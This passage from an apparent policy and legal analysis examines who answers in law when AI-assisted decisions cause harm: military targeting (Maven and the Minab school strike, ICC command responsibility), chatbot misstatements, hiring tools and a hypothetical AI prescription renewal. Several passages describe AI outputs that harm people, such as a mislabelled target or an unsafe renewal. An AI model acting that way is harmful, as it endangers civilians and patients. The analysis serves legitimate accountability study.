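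Officials and commentators often take the phrase to mean that a human must approve each strike. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 update, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A commander could therefore send a drone to hunt for enemy radar trucks over a stretch of desert without approving each strike. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field, though they can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

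On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" but does not define the right level of human judgment. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

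The 2023 text therefore seems to be current, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the human judgment requirement. That summer, Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established in the directive. Liang also reports that in June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the requirement into statute. The bill would make the military record the data and logic behind target selection and give operators a way to intervene. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

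The directive is about weapon systems and gives much less guidance on separate software that recommends targets to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the program that picked out a building would presumably need the same testing and review as the missile that hit it.

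### Australia's policy and the ninety-second decision

Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 covers AI use in defence generally, including recommendations. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the policy's three requirements are lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. The policy also confirms Australia's duty under article 36 of Additional Protocol I to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The protocol does not bind the United States, which reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

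The Cove points out that neither the policy nor Australia's published targeting doctrine sets the standard a commander should apply to an AI recommendation. In its example, an ally's model proposes a target with a confidence of 0.94. An Australian officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the officer's lawyer has thirty seconds to advise. Nobody has told the officer whether to follow the ally's procedures or Australia's, though the officer will answer under Australian law either way.

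The article suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime. For example, a second officer might have to approve riskier strikes, and the lawyer might ask whether evidence from outside the AI shows that the target is lawful. The lawyer's question seems especially useful because it gives the officer a reason for the strike that does not depend on a model nobody in the room can audit. It would also leave a record of what the officer knew, which matters a great deal if a prosecutor later examines the decision.

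### A commander's own orders, and other people's crimes

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a commander may be liable for her own conduct or for crimes her subordinates commit. Article 25 covers her own conduct, which includes ordering a crime. If she programs an autonomous weapon to attack a crowded market because she wants to kill the shoppers, she has committed a war crime herself. Her liability doesn't depend on whether the weapon has intentions, just as it wouldn't if she had used a rifle.

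It is much harder to convict an officer for a mistake. The relevant war crimes include *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians, or against a school that is not a military objective. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks lacks that intention, even if her mistake was careless.

Article 28 makes a military commander liable for crimes she did not order. Prosecutors must prove each of these elements:

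1. Forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over those forces.
3. She knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that they were committing such crimes or were about to.
4. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities for prosecution.
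5. The crimes resulted from her failure to exercise proper control.

Article 28 requires prosecutors to prove more about what a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, knew than it does for military commanders. They must show that the minister knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

### Yamashita, Čelebići and Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when his troops killed many thousands of civilians. He argued in his defence that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them, and that the American advance had broken his communications. An American military commission sentenced him to death. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene. It held that a commander has an affirmative duty to take measures within his power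 to protect civilians and prisoners of war.

The court did not decide whether the evidence proved Yamashita's guilt, and it set no clear test for what a commander must know. Justice Murphy objected in his dissent that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of his troops' crimes. He thought it especially unfair to condemn a general for losing control of his troops when American forces had been trying to break that control.

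The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal set clearer tests in the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 the trial judges held that control depends on a superior's "material ability" to prevent and punish crimes, whatever his formal title. They convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had influence in the area but no command over the guards.

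On appeal in 2001, the judges held that a superior "had reason to know" of crimes only if information available to him put him on notice. A commander who left a warning unread could still be liable, but he was not criminally liable merely for failing to look for information. The Rome Statute's standard, "should have known", appears stricter. An ICC pre-trial chamber has read it as requiring commanders to take steps to find out what their forces are doing.

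Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged while Bemba remained mostly in Congo. The ICC convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but in 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country. It held that a commander must do what is necessary and feasible but need not take every conceivable measure.

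The *Bemba* appeal judgment made the practical limits on remote commanders important to assessing their liability, but it did not exempt them. It left unsettled how closely prosecutors must connect a commander's failure to the crimes.

### What happens to each element when AI is involved

| Element of article 28 | An autonomous weapon selects the target | A person approves an AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
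| Crime by forces | Missing. A program is not a member of the forces, and it has no intent | Present only if the person had the state of mind the crime requires |
| Effective control | The commander may be able to recall the weapon or switch it off, but she cannot punish it | Present if she can prevent and punish the person's crimes |
| Knowledge | Test results may warn her that the weapon confuses civilians with soldiers, but she cannot know of a crime that nobody is committing | The same as for any subordinate. Signs that staff knowingly approve unlawful targets would put her on notice |
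| Necessary and reasonable measures | She can limit the area, duration and types of target, or suspend use. She has no offender to report for prosecution | She can also train staff, require a second approval and discipline offenders |
| Crime resulting from failure of control | Missing, because there is no crime by a subordinate | Prosecutors must connect her failure to the person's crime, not just to the software's error |

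Article 28 can therefore fail to make a commander liable even with a human in the process. Suppose targeting software labels a clinic as an ammunition store, and a lieutenant who believes the label approves a strike. His colonel has known for a month that the software often mislabels one as the other, but has told nobody. The colonel is more obviously at fault, but the lieutenant has probably committed no war crime, so article 28 does not make the colonel liable for one.

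The result changes if the lieutenant sees patients entering the clinic and approves the strike anyway. He may then have committed a crime, and the colonel may be liable if she failed to stop him when she should have known that he approved such strikes. Prosecutors would apply command responsibility just as they would if a human analyst, rather than an AI, had mislabelled the clinic.

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza shows how hard such facts are to prove. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers spent about twenty seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations before approving it. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not an autonomous system, and called the magazine's figures baseless. If the magazine was right, commanders who set that pace had reason to know that checks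 were poor. A prosecutor would still need to prove that someone under their command had committed a crime and that the commanders knew, or should have known, about it.

A commander might also rely on *Bemba* to argue that she could not feasibly audit a model that a contractor had built. This seems weaker than Bemba's own argument, because she might have been able to stop using the model without an investigation. Her argument is stronger if suspending the model would have exposed her troops to attack.

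### Punishing the decision to use the weapon

When no subordinate is guilty of a crime, prosecutors could charge the commander for her own decision to use an unreliable system. She would be reckless if she knew of a substantial risk that it would attack civilians and used it anyway without good reason. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of unlawful attacks on civilians. On that approach, the colonel who kept quiet about the clinic software might be guilty even though the lieutenant was not.

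The ICC would have more difficulty. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person must normally mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The pre-trial chamber in *Bemba* read this to exclude recklessness, so a commander who knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of hitting a clinic might not meet the test. National legislatures could create a suitable offence, but they would have to decide how much risk is criminal, since every weapon sometimes misses.

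Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also cause avoidable deaths if the alternative is slower or less precise. This is a good reason to compare a system with the other weapons the commander had, but the comparison would not protect the colonel who hid a known defect. An offence of reckless use that includes this comparison looks like the best way to punish individuals because it is based on the commander's actual fault.

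### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Another proposal would extend command responsibility by analogy to machines. A commander would be liable if she should have known that a machine was about to carry out an unlawful attack and failed to stop it. This would preserve the link between power and responsibility, and prosecutors would not have to show that she wanted civilians to die.

Courts could not easily make this change themselves, because article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Supporters could answer that this ban does not cover article 28, which describes a way of being liable for a crime rather than a crime itself, but the commander would still face prison for something the law had not clearly made punishable when she did it. A new treaty or statute could solve that problem for future cases, though its drafters would also have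 to replace the rules on punishing and reporting the subordinate, which make no sense for a machine.

### Weapons reviewers and developers

The people who test and build a system often know more about its weaknesses than the officer who uses it. A reviewer who hides evidence that a weapon cannot distinguish school buses from troop carriers seems more blameworthy than the officer who trusts the reviewer's certificate. Holding reviewers and developers accountable would give them a reason to report such faults.

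Criminal law is poorly suited to holding careless engineers responsible, however. The ICC can convict someone of helping with a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and most careless engineers have no such purpose. If the officer honestly trusted the certificate, there may also be no crime for the engineer to have helped with. The software may also have changed since the review. The Cove reports that scholars disagree about whether updating an AI model that recommends targets should require another article 36 review.

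Developers may also have little power over how armed forces use their models. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the AI company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly modify an AI system that their personnel depend on for missions. A developer whose customer insists on such terms has a better argument that the customer should answer for how it uses the system, though that argument would not excuse the developer for hiding a defect.

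### Making the state answer

A state can be responsible for a breach of the laws of war even if no individual is found guilty. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of people in its armed forces and must pay compensation, where appropriate, for breaches of the protocol or the Geneva Conventions. Similar customary rules apply to states outside the protocol. An army that fails to take feasible steps to verify a target can breach the laws of war even if nobody intended to hit civilians, and the state remains responsible for that breach if software selected or recommended the target.

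Victims rarely have a court where they can enforce this. One state's courts generally cannot hear claims about another state's military operations, and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both states. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran relied on a 1955 treaty to sue the United States in that court. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. It has since withdrawn from the treaty, so Iran could not rely on it to sue over a strike in 2026.

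When a state pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, and an officer who ignored a warning may lose nothing. State responsibility is therefore better suited to compensating victims than to deciding who deserves punishment.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The mission's conclusion is not a criminal conviction.

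Bloomberg published a detailed account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the review found flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline attributes the strike to AI alone, which goes further than those findings. The software was Maven, a Palantir system that processes intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

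| Subject | What is reasonably well established | What press reports or individuals allege | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | American forces used it in the campaign | Bloomberg reported that it recommended the school site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault | What information it displayed and how much staff relied on it |
| Intelligence | The site was a school when the missiles hit | Officials told reporters that data and images were out of date and that the military ignored warnings | Who received the warnings, and whether they concerned this building |
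| Human approval | No published official finding identifies who approved the strike | David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision | What that person saw, knew and had time to check |

Petraeus's belief is plausible because officers normally approve such strikes, but he had left the army long before the war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in June that a human makes the final decision. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Neither statement shows how carefully anyone checked the recommendation.

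The Pentagon has had plenty of time to settle some of these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, describes an investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on 13 July for the findings to be published. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

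If the press accounts are right, the person who approved the strike probably thought the school was a military site. Under the ICC's rules, that person would lack the intent needed for a war crime, and without an underlying crime a superior could not be liable under article 28. The UN mission's conclusion would then depend on a broader test, such as recklessness, or on evidence that someone knew more than the press has reported.

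The alleged warnings could change this. If an analyst had told the approving officer that children were using the building, he could hardly claim an honest mistake. If the warning reached only his superior, she would be in the same position as the colonel who knew about the clinic software. A general warning that Maven made errors would be weaker evidence against either of them.

The ICC is unlikely to hear the case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over the strike, but American officials would almost certainly refuse to cooperate. American military law has no separate offence of command responsibility for US officers, so a court martial would more likely consider dereliction of duty, the offence to which the *McCain*'s captain pleaded guilty.

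In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. It concluded the attack was not a war crime because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. The military could easily reach the same conclusion about Minab, whether the bad information came from Maven or from an analyst.

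### What governments have agreed about human control

Governments use different terms for the human control they want. The Cove contrasts the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states, not including Australia, supported in September 2025. These phrases might lead to different training and designs, but under all of them an attacker still has a duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

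Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

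Spoken promises can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and the Shenzhen statements are too vague to show one. Even Bessent's version does not specify which decisions need a human or what the human must do. It has political value, but a prosecutor could not use it to charge an officer.

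On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

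The decision creates no new duty for a commander while the experts work. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the result. If the members adopt a binding protocol, it will apply only to the states that accept it.

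## Who pays when the act causes harm

The families of people killed in a mistaken strike rarely have a court that can order compensation. Patients and job applicants can seek compensation in court, but they need a legal person to sue and enough evidence to win.

Suppose the Utah rancher who renews her lisinopril through an AI has started taking a potassium supplement. Lisinopril can raise potassium levels, and too much potassium can stop the heart. She mentions the supplement, the AI renews the prescription anyway, and she has a cardiac arrest. She may be able to sue the clinician named on the renewal, the clinician's employer, the company that runs the AI and the developer that built it, but she would have to prove something different against each.

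### The professional and the employer

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the rancher must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and so caused her injury. She will usually need an expert witness. A named prescriber who never saw the renewal could deny owing her any duty, because American courts often tie a doctor's duty to a treating relationship. If the prescriber did look at it, the dispute would be about what a competent clinician does with an AI recommendation, and an expert would have little settled practice to describe. The rancher must also show that a careful clinician would have stopped the renewal. This is easy to show if her answer about the supplement was on the screen, but much harder if the software had left it out of its summary.

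If the clinician is an employee, the rancher can also sue the employer for vicarious liability. She doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless, only that the clinician committed a wrong in the course of the job.

This claim fits AI badly because it requires a person to have done wrong. A clinic pays if its nurse overlooks the supplement, but if its software does, the patient has to look for someone whose earlier carelessness led to the mistake, such as the manager who bought the software without testing it. An employer could therefore reduce its liability by automating a job, even if the software made as many mistakes as the employee.

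Courts can avoid this result by treating what the software does as the conduct of the business that uses it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

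The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages.

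Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although he had no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested. In effect, he inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline did not explain. That was sensible, because an expert would have cost more than the C$650 in dispute. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned other lawyers that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

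A company facing a million-dollar claim would produce its test results and argue that it had been careful. The rancher would then have to identify a precaution the company should have taken and show that this precaution would have caught the supplement. Most of the evidence would be in the company's logs, and the company might have replaced the version of the model that made the mistake.

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) adds that companies can use the people who work alongside an AI to shield themselves from liability. A company could argue that the pharmacist should have noticed the supplement, even if the company had designed a process that gave pharmacists little chance to notice it.

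### Workday as an employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal court in California considered a claim against a software supplier instead of the businesses that used its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination after applying for more than a hundred jobs through its recruitment platform without success. He received one rejection less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

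Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company may be directly liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegation to software from delegation to a person. She treated Workday, a company with assets, as the agent, rather than its algorithm.

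Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical supplier that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally. If the supplier could not be their agent, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that Lin would not treat a supplier as an agent if an employer merely used the supplier's spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and reject everyone over forty. Chang draws the line where the supplier's product has a real influence on the decision, and would treat a recommendation as the decision if recruiters almost never override it.

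A principal normally has the right to control an agent, so one objection to treating Workday as the employers' agent is that employers cannot see how its models rank people. Chang answers that employers can still switch features off, override results or cancel the contract, and that a right of control exists even if nobody uses it. This answer is persuasive for an employer that can reconfigure the tool, but less so for one whose only real choice is to stop using it.

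No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to bring a collective action. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday filed two requests, asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

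Workday's filings show how hard causation is to prove. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether AI played a part.

Mobley's theory would help the rancher less than it helps job applicants, because it depends on the word "agent" in the discrimination statutes. She can sue the company that renewed her tablets without that theory, by alleging that the company itself was careless.

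### California's ban on blaming the AI

A defendant might also argue that the AI acted independently, breaking the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Assembly Bill 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which anyone who developed, modified or used an AI "may not assert" that it caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company.

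The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledges that no court had yet tested the autonomy defence. It gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. Under the bill, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the AI chose to accelerate, but the pedestrian would still have to prove that the testing was inadequate.

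TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The final wording largely addresses this by preserving the other defences, but that also limits what the law achieves, because a patient injured by carefully tested software still has no negligence claim. The law bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself but lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Defence lawyers will presumably try to present the first argument as the second, and courts will have to tell them apart.

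Other states have narrower bans. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Utah adopted a similar rule for generative AI in 2024, but it covers only breaches of the state's consumer protection laws, so it would not apply to the rancher's negligence claim.

### A defective product

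A product liability claim against the developer can succeed without proof that anyone was careless. In the United States, the rancher would generally have to show that the software was a product, that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused her injury.

American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods, and they disagree about whether to apply it to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The judge allowed the claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations.

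Proving a defect may be even harder. One bad renewal doesn't show that a system is defective, since a program that makes one serious mistake in 100,000 renewals may be safer than a doctor. Many states expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If the system is a large language model, the claimant may need an expert with access to the model and its training records.

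European law will soon favour claimants more. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

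The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. The developer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though some countries may remove this defence.

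The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A European patient in the rancher's position could claim under it, as could a sailor injured by faulty navigation software. A client who lost a lawsuit over an invented citation could not, nor could an investor who relied on a bad audit.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including against businesses that used AI they had not built. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National law therefore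 still governs these claims. A patient may benefit from European presumptions when suing the developer of a dosing tool, but not when suing a clinic that used the tool carelessly.

### What a contract adds, and what it takes away

A customer suing for breach of contract must prove that the company made a promise, broke it and caused her a loss by doing so. She does not have to prove carelessness if the company promised a particular result, but AI companies rarely promise one. Their terms usually disclaim accuracy and cap damages, as Doctronic's originally did.

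Courts do not enforce every disclaimer. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital made a patient sign before admission, because patients have little bargaining power and hospitals provide an essential service. A company also has to prove the terms it relies on. Air Canada lost its contractual defence in *Moffatt* because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

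AI can also make it hard to decide what a party to a contract knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were void for mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal treated the programmer's knowledge when writing the program as the relevant knowledge, and held by a majority that the exchange had broken its contract. This approach suited a program that followed fixed rules, but a programmer's knowledge would be a much poorer guide to a model that had learned its behaviour from data.

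### Dividing a $1 million loss

The rancher may have good claims against several parties and still not recover her whole loss. Suppose she is owed $1 million, with $600,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. A jury finds the AI company 60% at fault for inadequate testing. It finds the named prescriber, an independent contractor, 25% at fault because he or she saw the rancher's answer about the supplement and did nothing, and the pharmacist 15% at fault for dismissing a warning on the pharmacy's computer. The numbers are invented.

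Under *several* liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, the rancher can collect the full sum from any defendant, and a defendant who pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. The choice matters most if the company is insolvent. The last column of the table assumes that the prescriber and pharmacist divide the company's share in proportion to their own fault.

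| | Fault | Everyone can pay | Company pays nothing: several liability | Company pays nothing: joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 60% | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Named prescriber | 25% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $625,000 |
| Pharmacist | 15% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $375,000 |
| **Rancher receives** | | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$1,000,000** |

Utah uses several liability. Under section 78B-5-818 of the Utah Code, each defendant owes damages only in proportion to its own fault, so the rancher would not recover the company's $600,000 share. Patients are particularly at risk of going uncompensated under this rule when a start-up with few assets is at fault. Joint and several liability would protect the rancher, but a pharmacist who was 15% at fault would pay more than a third of the damages. California compromises on many injury claims by making liability joint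 for economic losses and several for pain and suffering. Under the new European directive, all businesses liable for the same defective product are jointly and severally liable to the injured person.

Utah juries can also assign fault to people outside the lawsuit, such as a developer the rancher did not sue, which would reduce everyone else's share. But they can assign fault only to persons, and Utah law denies AI that status, so a company could not ask the jury to assign any to the software. The jury could assign some to the rancher if she had left the supplement out of her answers, and she would recover nothing if her share reached 50%.

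If the prescriber were the company's employee, the company would be vicariously liable for her 25% in addition to being liable for its own 60%. That would help the rancher only if the company could pay.

### Does Utah's malpractice cap protect the company?

Utah caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases against health care providers at $450,000. The cap does not apply to medical bills or lost earnings, and in 2015 the state's Supreme Court held that applying it to wrongful death cases is unconstitutional. The cap would not affect the invented award above, which includes $400,000 for pain and suffering. If that part were $700,000, the cap would remove $250,000 from a claim against the prescriber or pharmacist alone.

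Whether it would protect an AI company without a medical licence is unsettled. The statute defines a health care provider to include hospitals, physicians, pharmacists and many others, plus "others rendering similar care and services", and does not expressly require a licence. A company whose AI renews prescriptions could plausibly argue that it provides similar care. The rancher could answer that the state licenses the listed professions and institutions, and that a promise not to enforce the licensing law did not make the company one of them.

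The rancher seems to have the better argument, because the company would be claiming a protection for health care providers without meeting the usual conditions for becoming one. Claiming the cap would also be awkward if the company's terms denied that it provided medical care. But the definition is broad, and a court could reasonably decide that the same cap should apply to the same kind of mistake.

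### Indemnities and insurance

Businesses that expect a lawsuit can agree in advance who will bear the cost by using an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's loss. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than ten thousand customers, and argues that the industry could therefore adapt to supplier liability. A pharmacy might ask an AI company to indemnify it for claims over bad renewals. But the indemnity would be worth little if the company were insolvent, and it wouldn't stop the patient from suing the pharmacy.

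Insurance is more useful to her because an insurer can usually pay even if its customer cannot. Utah requires liability policies to provide that the customer's insolvency does not reduce what the insurer owes to injured people. But the policy must cover the claim, and insurers have begun to exclude AI.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover professionals and company directors. It applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

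These exclusions reflect a reasonable worry that a faulty model could injure patients at hundreds of clinics in the same week, whereas careless doctors usually make their mistakes separately. But the Berkley wording excludes much more than that. If a solicitor signed an AI-drafted contract without reading it, that would be ordinary negligence, yet the insurer could refuse to pay because the claim arose from the use of AI.

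Other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI errors, and Doctronic says it has one. The rancher can claim the insolvent company's $600,000 share from its insurer, up to the policy's limit, if the policy covers AI renewals, but she probably cannot if it has an exclusion like Berkley's.

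## Whether the responsible human can check the AI's work

The imaginary jury that found the rancher's prescriber 25% at fault assumed that a competent clinician would have acted on the potassium supplement. Courts similarly assumed that competent lawyers would have caught the invented case in the filings that the Kansas lawyers signed unread. That was reasonable, because anyone who looked up the case would have found that it did not exist. Other errors are much harder to catch. A doctor may read a plausible diagnosis carefully, agree with it and still be wrong. If professionals often miss such errors, requiring their signatures gives patients someone to blame but does little to protect them.

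### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as when a clinician approves a prescription renewal because the AI recommended it, despite a warning in the patient's notes. It also leads to errors of omission, such as when a clinician overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the AI raised no alert.

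According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable the user is. So making professionals answer for the result may help somewhat. But the bias can get worse when the AI has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A doctor who has watched an AI get 300 renewals right has good reason to trust it but has had little practice at spotting its mistakes. Tsipursky raises the same concern about junior ships' officers in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, because routine voyages may never reveal that they have stopped questioning the software.

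### Wrong advice to doctors and cadets

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases; the other half received unaltered recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

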